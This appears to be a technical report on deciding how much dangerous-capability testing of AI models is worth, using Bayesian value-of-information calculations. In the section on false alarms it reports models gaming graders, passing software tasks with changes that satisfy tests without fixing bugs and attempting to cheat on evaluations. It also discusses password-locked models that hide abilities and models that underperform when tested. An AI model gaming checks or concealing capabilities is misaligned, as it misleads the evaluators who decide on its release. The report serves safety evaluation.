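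That 20% is an average over eight-hour tasks, whereas p is the probability that the model reaches the stated level on one particular task. If the stated level is one success in ten attempts, p is 100% when the model would succeed in a fifth of its attempts at every eight-hour task, but 20% when it would always succeed on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest. The evaluator needs results for individual tasks to tell these cases apart.

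Earlier models provide a second kind of evidence. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of hacking task leading models can handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model released six months after its predecessor should handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. But this estimate depends on the token budget. With 50 million tokens per task, the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper, and the task length that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the test suite, so a predecessor's success makes a hazard likely but not certain.

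Long extrapolations are much weaker evidence. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on an online forum, fitted four shapes of growth curve to METR's results. All four fitted about equally well but gave different forecasts. The linear curve put the first models able to do 125-year tasks between mid-2031 and late 2033, while the quadratic curve allowed for mid-2028. This should be less of a problem for an evaluator who only needs to forecast the next model, though a sudden jump would still be a surprise.

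The evaluator has to rely on expert judgement for whatever the data can't settle. Each expert should see the same written statement and answer before hearing anyone else's estimate. The answer should be a number, because "unlikely" can mean 1% to one person and 20% to another. Suppose three experts answer 0.5%, 2% and 8%. Their arithmetic mean is 3.5% and their geometric mean is 2%. Both are below the break-even probability of 4.8%, so the default act is still to release the model, but EVPI is $35 million with the arithmetic mean and $20 million with the geometric mean. The evaluator should pick the averaging method before seeing the answers.

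An analyst can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the experts knew that an earlier round had found nothing, their answers already reflect that result, and applying Bayes' rule to that round again would make p too low.

### From attempts to a hit rate

Suppose that, if the hazard is present, each attempt shows it with probability s, and that the attempts are independent. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so the hit rate is

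d = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

AISI illustrates the effect of budgets with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Here is what five attempts would do at each budget, starting from the running example's prior of 2%:

| Tokens per attempt | s | Hit rate of five attempts | p after a null result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 million | 5% | 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% | 1.6% |
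| 50 million | 30% | 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% | 0.34% |

Both evaluators could report that five attempts found nothing, but the one with the larger budget has much better grounds for reassurance.

Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the capability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use. If a fifth of the attempts at 50 million tokens ended that way, s would drop from 30% to 24% and d from 83% to 75%. If a model underperforms when tested, for whatever reason, d also falls.

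A bigger difficulty is that s must be the success rate for the hazard in question, while evaluators usually have an average over many tasks. Suppose the 5% average comes from a suite in which the model succeeds half the time on one task in ten and never on the others. With five attempts per task, the model would solve 9.7% of the tasks, not the 23% expected if every task had a 5% success rate. It could never solve more than 10%, however many attempts it made.

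*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) found this kind of spread in repeated attempts by a family of small models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems fell far more slowly, as a power law, because a few problems with tiny success rates made up more and more of the remaining failures.

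An evaluator can allow for this by treating s as uncertain. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) model the spread of success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values from 0 to 1. They fit the curve to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, then average 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ over it. With a total of 10,000 samples, their method predicted success rates over many attempts better than earlier methods. They also recommend using each new attempt on the problem that looks hardest, because easily solved problems provide little information about what happens after many attempts.

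This can make a large difference. If s is fixed at 5%, a hundred attempts all fail only 0.6% of the time. If s instead follows a beta distribution with the same mean but most of its weight near zero (parameters 0.5 and 9.5), they all fail 29% of the time, so the hit rate of a hundred attempts falls from over 99% to 71%.

Kazdan and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. This assumption does not hold for common elicitation methods in which a model reflects on its failures or repairs its code after seeing an error. For those methods, the evaluator has to measure the hit rate of the whole procedure.

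### What larger token budgets find

A cap on tokens can make a round's hit rate very low. In AISI's tests, models solved 8% of the hacking tasks only when they used between 10 million and 50 million tokens. For a hazard that takes similarly many tokens to elicit, a round capped at 10 million tokens has a hit rate near zero, and repeating the round wouldn't help much. The 8% is a rough figure because AISI had too few runs to estimate true success rates precisely.

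McFadyen and colleagues looked for the same effect in other fields. Their main experiment tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. All six used the same simple scaffold, which allowed up to 999 answers per attempt and replaced earlier steps with a summary when the record grew too long. A separate model ended an attempt once the answers began to repeat.

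For each benchmark, the table compares the largest budget that evaluators commonly use with the study's budget. The gains are averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Mean gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
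| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. AISI's summary of the work reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems.

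The study also included AISI's data from two hacking benchmarks. On 71 short challenges, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Claude Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps. To interpret a plateau, evaluators therefore need to look at the score at which it occurs.

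Newer models solved more tasks than older ones on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis. They also solved tasks more reliably on all but HealthBench, but used fewer tokens on only four of the six. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving. An evaluator who sets the budget at the point where last year's model stopped improving may therefore stop testing the new one too soon.

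Feedback can affect a model's score as much as the number of tokens it uses. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Feedback didn't significantly change eventual success on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench. Someone attacking a computer system can often see whether an exploit has worked, so a round of hacking tests without that feedback may have a lower hit rate than the hazard statement requires.

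### One long attempt or many short ones

In AISI's illustration, the formula favours short attempts. If each attempt at 2 million tokens has a 5% chance of finding the capability, 25 of them would find it 72% of the time, while one attempt at 50 million, which uses the same number of tokens, would find it 30% of the time. This advantage applies to the particular hazard being tested only if a short attempt also has a 5% chance of showing that hazard.

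For many tasks, an attempt with far fewer tokens than the task usually needs probably has almost no chance of success. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues studied two agent evaluations task by task in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* and found that the number of tokens needed to solve any one task varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. A model's chance of success on a single task therefore follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero until the budget approaches that range and then climbing. The average success rate rises smoothly because it combines many such curves that climb at different budgets. If eliciting a hazardous capability takes about 20 million tokens, 25 attempts at 2 million tokens each will almost certainly miss it.

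The time a human would need for a task roughly indicates the token budget at which an agent's success rate starts to climb. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has tested it only for hacking and software engineering. Its simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

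Jorgensen and colleagues also tested how far a few short runs can replace a full evaluation, which takes five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens. With just 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, a Bayesian model could tell successive generations of AI models apart, but it was still hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. A small pilot can therefore improve the estimate of p by showing how capable the model is in general, but it can't replace a full-length attempt at the hazard itself.

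Once each attempt has a large enough budget, running more attempts may help more than making each one longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems on four benchmarks with what independent attempts would achieve using the same number of tokens. Several agents improved faster than independent attempts at first, but their improvement slowed as the budget grew. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that answers to individual tasks switched between right and wrong as the budget rose, so even at a large budget, one failure is weak evidence that the agent can't do the task.

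The benefit of repeated attempts depends on the task. When McFadyen and colleagues split each benchmark's maximum budget among ten attempts, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions solved at least once rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro the increase was only 2.8 points, and three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with a split budget. For a hazard that involves many steps, the evaluator should first make each attempt long enough to finish, then use the remaining budget for repeats.

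### Estimating false alarms

The running example sets f to zero, which is reasonable only if somebody checks every apparent success. A model can pass a test without the capability by finding the solution online or exploiting a flaw in the grading. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test records for such cases and found that one model had passed 5 of 498 software tasks with changes that satisfied the automatic tests without properly fixing the bug. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports attempts by every model in its analysis.

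A capability estimate can depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. METR (2026) estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

If each attempt by a harmless model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false pass, a round of 5,000 attempts has a 99% chance of producing at least one. f should therefore be the chance that at least one false pass from the round survives review. If reviewers missed one false pass in a thousand, f would be about 0.5%, and an apparent success would raise p from 2% to 55%. With f at 5%, it would raise p to only 11%.

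Evaluators can measure f with tasks that have no honest solution, since every pass is then false. These tasks are a fair comparison because f applies when the hazard is absent, and a model without the capability also has no honest way to pass. CAISI describes benchmarks that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic altered to have no honest solution. Some leading models cheated on them in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI saw no clear link between capability and attempted cheating in its own hacking tests, so an evaluator should measure f on the model under test instead of using a figure from an older one.

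### Measuring the hit rate with planted capabilities

Because evaluators can't calculate a hit rate from hazards they don't know about, they can instead hide a known capability and check whether a round finds it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with "password-locked" models. They trained a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

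Fine-tuning worked well in most of these tests. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, recovered most of the performance in many cases where the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could tell good answers from bad. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, which could happen if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of human experts.

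To estimate a hit rate from such an experiment, the evaluator plants a range of capabilities, runs the planned round on each without the password, and counts how many reach the level in the hazard statement. If 6 of 20 did, the estimate of d would be 0.3, as in the running example. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.54, so testing 20 planted capabilities leaves a lot of uncertainty.

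The estimate of d will be too high if the planted hazards are easier to find than natural ones. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that success on an easily unlocked model shows only that the lock was weak, and that prompting and further training have been enough to unlock password-locked models. The evaluator also has to confirm that the model still has the ability when given the password. If the training destroyed the ability, no search can find it, and the estimate of d will be too low.

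Evaluators can check d without planting capabilities by using ones discovered later. They can take tasks that a model eventually solved at 50 million tokens and estimate how many it would have solved in last year's standard round. This also overstates d, because it leaves out capabilities that no method has found yet.

The level of the plant matters as well. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, arrange dangers on a single scale y and let r(y) stand for how sensitive the tests are at each level. In their model, the chance of detecting that a system at level y₁ has passed a threshold y* is

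1 − exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from y* to y₁

If r is 0.36 throughout, testers detect a system one unit past the threshold 30% of the time and a system two units past it 51% of the time. A round tested only on strong plants will therefore seem better than it is at finding a model that has just become dangerous. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity is hard to quantify. They advise testers to divide their effort between tests for severe dangers and tests close to what current models can do.

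### Why rounds are not independent

The running example's round consists of 5,000 attempts and has a hit rate of 0.3. If the attempts were independent, that hit rate would mean the model succeeds only about once in 14,000 attempts. A more natural explanation is that the evaluator doesn't know whether the method suits the hazard. If it does, some of the attempts will probably succeed. If it doesn't, perhaps because every attempt is too short, nearly all of them will fail for the same reason, and so will another 5,000 attempts with the same method.

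This changes the value of a second round. When the default is to release and f is zero, a round averts the loss L only if the hazard is present and the round finds it, so its value is p × d × L. After one null result, p falls from 2% to 1.41%. If the rounds are independent, a second is worth 0.0141 × 0.3 × $1 billion, or $4.2 million. If instead there is a 30% chance that the method always finds the hazard when it is present and a 70% chance that it never does, a null result means that either the hazard is absent or the method can't find it, so repeating the method is worth nothing.

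Most cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the hit rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05, for an average of 0.275, and everything else is as in the running example. The table applies the myopic rule as null results accumulate, first with this uncertain hit rate and then with one known to be 0.275. Values are for the next round, which costs $1 million.

| Null results so far | p, uncertain d | Value of next round | p, known d | Value of next round |
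| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00% | $5.50 million | 2.00% | $5.50 million |
| 1 | 1.46% | $2.99 million | 1.46% | $4.01 million |
| 2 | 1.16% | $1.72 million | 1.06% | $2.92 million |
| 3 | 0.99% | $1.06 million | 0.77% | $2.12 million |
| 4 | 0.89% | $0.73 million: stop | 0.56% | $1.54 million |
| 5 | | | 0.41% | $1.12 million |
| 6 | | | 0.30% | $0.81 million: stop |

Under the rule, an evaluator who is uncertain of the method's hit rate stops after four null results, when the chance that the hazard is present is still 0.89%. An evaluator who knows the hit rate continues to six, which lowers the chance to about a third of that, 0.30%.

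Each null result is evidence against both the hazard and the method's ability to find it. After four null results, the chance that the method is weak, if the hazard is present, has risen from 50% to 93%, and the average hit rate has fallen from 27.5% to 8.2%. This doesn't show that the method is poor in general, since even an excellent one would find nothing in a harmless model. But a fifth round matters only if the hazard is present, and in that case the method is probably weak.

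An evaluator can estimate how strong this dependence is by running the same round twice on each planted capability and measuring how many of those missed by the first run are found by the second. If rounds were independent, the second run would find 27.5% of the missed capabilities. With the mixture of 0.5 and 0.05, it would find 20.5%.

The rule can therefore stop testing because more runs of the same method aren't worth their cost, even though the model may still be dangerous. After the four null results, releasing the model still carries an expected loss of $8.9 million, which is a reason to check whether a different method would be worth its cost. A method with a 30% hit rate would be worth about $2.7 million. If a method cost $1 million, it would break even at a hit rate of 11.3%.

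Testers usually have several elicitation methods to consider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions testing a version of the model without trained refusals, giving it tools, and making small changes to its weights or activations. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a METR study in which the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version on certain agentic tasks.

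The hit rate for the new method has to be its chance of finding a hazard that the old method has already missed. That may be well below its hit rate on an untested model, because the two methods can share a weakness. If the hazard takes 50 million tokens to show and both methods stop at 10 million, the new method won't find it even with a better prompt.

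## Calculating what one more round is worth

With estimates of the losses, the prior p, the hit rate d and the false-alarm rate f, an evaluator can calculate the EVSI of a round in the same way as for the umbrella forecast:

1. List the results the round might give.
2. Work out the probability of each result.
3. Use Bayes' rule to find the posterior after each result.
4. At each posterior, pick the act with the lower expected loss.
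5. Average those losses, weighted by the probabilities of the results, and subtract the average from the expected loss of the default act.

The simplest kind of round has two results: null, and positive, which means that the round appears to show the hazard. A hazardous model gives a positive result with probability d and a harmless one with probability f, so:

P(positive) = pd + (1 − p)f

P(null) = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

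For the first round of the running example, where p is 2%, d is 0.3 and f is zero, the steps give:

| Result | Probability | p afterwards | Best act | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.6% | 100% | Restrict | $0 |
| Null | 99.4% | 1.41% | Release | $14.1 million |

The average loss is 0.994 × $14.1 million, or $14.0 million. Releasing the model now has an expected loss of $20 million, so the round's EVSI is $6.0 million. The round costs $1 million, which leaves an expected net gain of $5.0 million.

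*The Last Expectation* (Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub, 2026) describes an equivalent formula that averages savings instead of losses. For each result, the saving is the expected loss of the default act minus that of the best act. After a null result, the developer still releases the model, so the saving is zero. A positive result has a 0.6% probability and saves the whole $1 billion, so the average saving is again $6.0 million.

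### Finding a hazard and clearing a model

When there are no false alarms, the five steps reduce to one short formula for each default act.

Suppose the default is to release. After a positive result the developer restricts the model and loses nothing. After a null result it releases the model, and loses L if the hazard was there and the round missed it, which has probability p(1 − d). The expected loss with the round is therefore p(1 − d)L, and without it pL, so:

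EVSI = pL − p(1 − d)L = pdL

Now suppose the default is to restrict. A positive result changes nothing. After a null result the developer can either stay with restriction or switch to release. Counting the probability of the null result, restriction contributes (1 − p)D to the average loss and release contributes p(1 − d)L. The developer takes the smaller, so:

EVSI = max(0, (1 − p)D − p(1 − d)L)

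A round needs a much higher hit rate to justify releasing a model than to stop a planned release. At a prior of 20%, a null result from the running example's round lowers p to 14.9%, still far above the break-even probability of 4.8%. The developer would restrict the model whatever the round found, so the EVSI is zero. The hit rate would have to exceed 80% for a null result to change that decision. At a hit rate of 90%, a null result would lower p to 2.4% and the round would be worth $20 million.

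With a hit rate of 0.3, EVSI rises with p until it reaches $14.3 million at the break-even probability. It then falls quickly, reaching zero at a prior of 6.7%. Friedli and colleagues found a similar peak in an engineering example where the options were to do nothing or to make a repair that removes all risk of failure. The chance of failure was 0.7% and a failure cost 1 million. A measurement was worth most, about 4,900, when the repair cost about 7,000, the point where the default act switched between repairing and doing nothing.

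### The running example round by round

The table gives the updated pdL after each null result. The calculation assumes that rounds are independent, that each has a hit rate of 0.3, and that no other round can follow the one being valued.

| Null results so far | p | EVSI of next round | Net gain after $1 million cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00% | $6.00 million | $5.00 million |
| 1 | 1.41% | $4.23 million | $3.23 million |
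| 2 | 0.99% | $2.97 million | $1.97 million |
| 3 | 0.70% | $2.09 million | $1.09 million |
| 4 | 0.49% | $1.46 million | $0.46 million |
| 5 | 0.34% | $1.03 million | $0.03 million |
| 6 | 0.24% | $0.72 million | −$0.28 million: stop |

The evaluator runs six rounds and stops if all six are null. There is a 98.2% chance that they are, in which case the developer spends $6 million, finds nothing and releases the model. The testing is worth its cost because of the 1.8% chance that at least one round finds something.

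The same rule can be written as a threshold for p. As long as release is the default, pdL is less than c exactly when

p < c / (dL)

In the example, the threshold is $1 million / (0.3 × $1 billion), or 0.33%. An evaluator can calculate the threshold once and then only has to update p. Each null result multiplies the odds of the hazard by 1 − d, here 0.7. The odds start at 1 to 49 and have to fall below 1 to 299, which takes ln(299/49) / ln(1/0.7) ≈ 5.07 null results, rounded up to six.

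A lower hit rate raises the threshold for stopping. With a hit rate of 0.1 and the same cost, the evaluator would stop once p fell below 1%. That would take seven null results and leave a 0.97% chance of the hazard, four times the chance left in the table. If the hit rate were below 0.05, even the first round wouldn't be worth $1 million.

### Adding false alarms

A false alarm leads the developer to restrict a harmless model and lose D. With release as the default, the EVSI becomes

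EVSI = max(0, pdL − (1 − p)fD)

For the first round of the running example, that is $6.0 million minus $0.49 million for each percentage point of f, down to a minimum of zero:

| False-alarm rate, f | p after a positive result | EVSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | $6.0 million |
| 2% | 23.4% | $5.0 million |
| 5% | 10.9% | $3.6 million |
| 10% | 5.8% | $1.1 million |
| 15% | 3.9% | $0 |

The EVSI reaches zero when f is about 12%. Above that, even a positive result leaves p below the break-even probability, so the developer would release the model anyway. The round stops being worth its $1 million cost when f reaches about 10%.

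False alarms also make the evaluator stop earlier. With f at 2%, successive rounds are worth $5.0 million, $3.3 million, $2.1 million, $1.2 million and $0.6 million, so the evaluator stops after four null results instead of six. The chance of the hazard is then 0.53%. As p falls, a larger share of positive results would be false, while each false alarm still costs $50 million.

Checking a positive result can be worth far more than running another round. At an f of 2%, about three-quarters of first-round positives are false. Restricting the model because of a single positive has an expected loss of $38.3 million, so a review that could tell real successes from false ones would be worth that much. Repeating the round would be worth nothing, because even a null result would leave p far too high for release.

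When restriction is the default, a false alarm keeps a harmless model restricted. The EVSI is then max(0, (1 − p)(1 − f)D − p(1 − d)L). At a prior of 20% and a hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate f of 10% reduces the EVSI from $20 million to $16 million.

### Counting successes

A round of repeated attempts gives a number of successes, which can be more informative than a yes or no. Suppose the written definition of the hazard requires the model to succeed in at least 10% of attempts. The unknown quantity is then the model's success rate s, and p is the probability that s is at least 10%.

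A beta distribution, which has parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b), is a convenient prior for s. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, show how to build one from an expert's best estimate and the number of observations the expert says it counts as. An estimate of 30% that counts as ten observations becomes Beta(3, 7). An evaluator who estimates a success rate of 1 in 38, and says the estimate counts as 38 attempts, would use Beta(1, 37). Under this prior, the probability that the success rate is at least 10% is 0.9³⁷, or 2.03%, which is close to the running example's prior.

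If the attempts are independent given s, updating is just addition. After k successes in n attempts, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Before the round, the probability of seeing k successes is

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and B is the beta function, which spreadsheets and statistical software can calculate. Here are the results for 20 attempts, with L and D as before:

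| Successes in 20 attempts | Probability | p afterwards | Best act | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 64.9% | 0.25% | Release | $2.5 million |
| 1 | 23.2% | 1.81% | Release | $18.1 million |
| 2 or more | 11.9% | 12.2% | Restrict | $43.9 million |

The average loss is $11.0 million, compared with $20.3 million for releasing the model now, so the EVSI is $9.3 million. A single success slightly lowers p, because one success in 20 suggests a rate below 10%. Two successes raise p to 6.7%, enough to make restriction the better act.

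The EVSI rises with the number of attempts, but with diminishing returns. It is $13.1 million for 50 attempts and $15.6 million for 100, against an EVPI of $20.3 million. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found the same pattern when they valued a study to check a model that predicts deaths after heart attacks. At one treatment threshold, perfect information was worth 1,004 more high-risk patients correctly identified per year, net of false alarms. A study of 1,000 patients was worth 806 of those, and going beyond 4,000 patients added little.

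The loss can also depend on s. A model that succeeds in half its attempts would probably do more harm than one that succeeds in a tenth, so an evaluator might replace L with a curve L(s) and average it over the posterior. The five steps stay the same, but the averages may no longer have a simple formula.

A beta distribution also describes only one success rate, while most rounds cover many tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* uses beta distributions for individual tasks. For a group of tasks, it uses a hierarchical model in which the log odds of success are normally distributed across tasks. It uses this instead of a beta-binomial model because the computation is more reliable. Updating the hierarchical model takes more than adding counts, so the evaluator has to simulate.

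### Nested simulation

The standard method is nested Monte Carlo simulation, which uses one loop of random draws inside another. Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, describe it for medical studies. For elicitation it would work like this:

1. Draw a possible truth from the prior, such as a success rate for every task.
2. Simulate the round's results as if that truth held.
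3. Draw many possible truths from the posterior given those results.
4. Calculate the loss of each act for every draw in step 3, average the losses for each act, and keep the smaller average.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times and average the losses kept.
6. Subtract that average from the expected loss of the default act.

The outer loop simulates possible results of the round. For each result, the inner loop works out what the developer would believe and do. If the outer loop has 1,000 repeats and the inner loop has 1,000 draws, the evaluator must calculate the losses a million times. This is quick if L and D are fixed, but it takes nearly twelve days if L comes from a detailed risk model that takes a second to run.

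Using too few draws in the inner loop introduces a bias. Chance makes some averages too low, and choosing the smaller average favours those errors. The estimated loss after testing is then too low and the EVSI too high, which could lead an evaluator to run a round that isn't worth its cost.

With a beta prior, the evaluator can skip the inner loop, because the posterior comes from adding the observed counts to the prior's parameters. Sadatsafavi and colleagues draw a true parameter value, simulate the data, update the counts, choose the best action and record how well it does under the value they drew. This was more than 30 times faster than their method of repeatedly resampling patient records.

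Rare results make simulation noisy. In the running example's first round, only about six of every 1,000 simulated rounds would be positive. With 1,000 simulated rounds and exact posteriors, averaging the savings would give a standard error of about $2.4 million on an answer of $6.0 million. Averaging the remaining losses instead, and subtracting the average from $20 million, would reduce the standard error to about $34,000, because the remaining loss is $14.1 million in nearly every round.

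The better formula depends on the problem. In Friedli and colleagues' first test case, averaging savings was more accurate when the repair was expensive, and averaging losses was more accurate when it was cheap. Throughout, a weighted combination of the two did at least as well as averaging losses. They also tried importance sampling, which simulates influential results more often than they would occur and gives each a lower weight. In one setting, the typical error was 122 with importance sampling and 398 with samples spread evenly over the possible values.

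### Regression instead of an inner loop

Health economists now usually have faster options. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, point out that the burden of nested simulation had limited EVSI to a small number of published examples. They proposed replacing the inner loop with a regression. Applied to elicitation, the method has five steps:

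1. Draw several thousand possible truths from the prior and calculate the loss of each act under each one.
2. For each truth, simulate one set of results and summarise it in a few numbers, such as the count of successes.
3. Fit a flexible curve that predicts the difference in loss between release and restriction from the summary.
4. Read off the fitted difference for each simulated result. It estimates how much worse release would be than restriction after that result.
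5. If release is the default, replace every negative difference with zero and average. The average is the EVSI.

The regression works because it estimates what the inner loop calculates, the average given the result. In the example with 20 attempts, the evaluator could group the simulated cases by number of successes instead of fitting a curve. Among cases with no successes, the average loss from release would be close to the $2.5 million that the beta distribution gave.

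The summary has to capture everything in the results that bears on the decision. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* describes a summary for survival trials, in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. It consists of the number of deaths or other events and the total time at risk. An evaluator whose attempts sometimes hit a token cap could try using the number of successes and the total tokens used. But many short attempts can miss what one long attempt would find, so the summary would also have to include the length of the attempts.

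Kunst, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently*, compare regression with three other shortcuts:

| Method | How it shortens the calculation | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | Predicts the loss from a summary of the results | Struggles when a study measures more than five or six outcomes |
| Importance sampling | Reweights one set of draws by how well each explains the results | Can become inaccurate for large studies |
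| Gaussian approximation | Pulls the prior draws towards their mean, by less for larger studies | Can be inaccurate if the prior is worth few observations |
| Moment matching | Runs the inner loop for only 30 to 50 simulated results, then rescales | Needs many reruns of the model and can be inaccurate for studies with fewer than ten participants |

Heath and colleagues tested all four on three health models. The estimates were similar, but the shortcuts took minutes or hours, while nested simulation took weeks. Regression is probably the easiest to start with for most elicitation rounds, because it needs only one set of simulated losses and can value rounds of many sizes without extra computing for larger ones. Jackson and colleagues provide free software that takes a list of proposed sample sizes and does this for yes-or-no outcomes.

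Jackson and colleagues needed more than 5,000 draws in their example to fit the curve reliably when several quantities were uncertain. The evaluator may need many more for a rare hazard, because only about 2% of the draws will contain it. The evaluator can test the set-up on a case with a known answer, such as the $9.3 million for 20 attempts, before using it on a harder one.

### Choosing the size of a batch

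Sometimes an evaluator has to commit to several rounds at once, perhaps because a contractor sells them as a package, and has to find the size with the greatest net gain. In the running example, a batch of m independent rounds has a hit rate of 1 − 0.7ᵐ, so its EVSI is $20 million × (1 − 0.7ᵐ):

| Rounds in batch | Hit rate | EVSI | Cost | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | $6.00 million | $1 million | $5.00 million |
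| 2 | 51% | $10.20 million | $2 million | $8.20 million |
| 3 | 66% | $13.14 million | $3 million | $10.14 million |
| 4 | 76% | $15.20 million | $4 million | $11.20 million |
| 5 | 83% | $16.64 million | $5 million | $11.64 million |
| 6 | 88% | $17.65 million | $6 million | $11.65 million |
| 7 | 92% | $18.35 million | $7 million | $11.35 million |
| 8 | 94% | $18.85 million | $8 million | $10.85 million |

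Six rounds give the greatest net gain, but any batch of four to seven rounds comes within 5% of it. *Plots of Value of Information measures* (Jackson, 2024) shows a similar pattern for a chemotherapy trial. The best size was 450 patients in each arm, with an expected net gain of £84.1 million, but any size from 250 to 750 came within 5% of that. Jackson suggests that decision-makers might accept the cheapest study in such a range, since the costs and the number of people affected are uncertain. In the running example, running four rounds instead of six would save $2 million in testing and reduce the net gain by about $450,000.

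Rounds that run at the same time can share costs. Half of each round's $1 million is the cost of delaying the launch. If every round in the batch ran in the same week, the developer would pay for that delay once, and each round would add only $500,000. The best batch would then have seven rounds and a net gain of $14.4 million. A one-off cost, such as a new $2 million scaffold, lowers the net gain of every batch equally, so it doesn't change the best size, though it could make the whole batch not worth running.

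An evaluator can compare different kinds of round in the same way. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* uses regression to compare 24 designs for a trial of a weight-maintenance programme, with 3,000 simulated outcomes for each. In elicitation, an evaluator might choose between three of the running example's $1 million rounds and one $3 million round with a hit rate of 0.6. The $3 million round has a net gain of $9.0 million, while the three $1 million rounds have a combined net gain of $10.1 million if they are independent. If the three rounds all use a method that either always finds the hazard or never does, the second and third add no information, and the net gain from all three is only $3.0 million.

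## Looking more than one round ahead

An evaluator decides again after every result, so a round can be worth running for what it makes possible later. The myopic rule leaves out this later value. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) points out that a myopic procedure is inconsistent, because it values the next test on the assumption that it will be the last, then allows another. The non-myopic rule drops this assumption but takes more calculation.

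### The Bellman equation

At any probability p, the evaluator has three options: release the model, restrict it, or pay for another round and decide again. Write V(p) for the lowest expected loss that any plan can achieve from p, counting the cost of its rounds. Then

V(p) = min( pL, (1 − p)D, c + E[V(p′)] )

where p′ is the posterior after the round and E averages over the results the round might give. This is the Bellman equation for stopping. V appears on both sides because the value of a round depends on how well the evaluator can choose after it.

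Now write S(p) for the expected loss from stopping at once, which is the smaller of pL and (1 − p)D. The difference G(p) = S(p) − V(p) is what the freedom to go on testing is worth. It is never negative, because the evaluator can always decline to use that freedom. Running a round beats stopping by S(p) − c − E[V(p′)]. Subtracting and adding E[S(p′)], the expected loss from stopping straight after the round, splits this into two parts:

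advantage of a round = (EVSI − c) + E[G(p′)]

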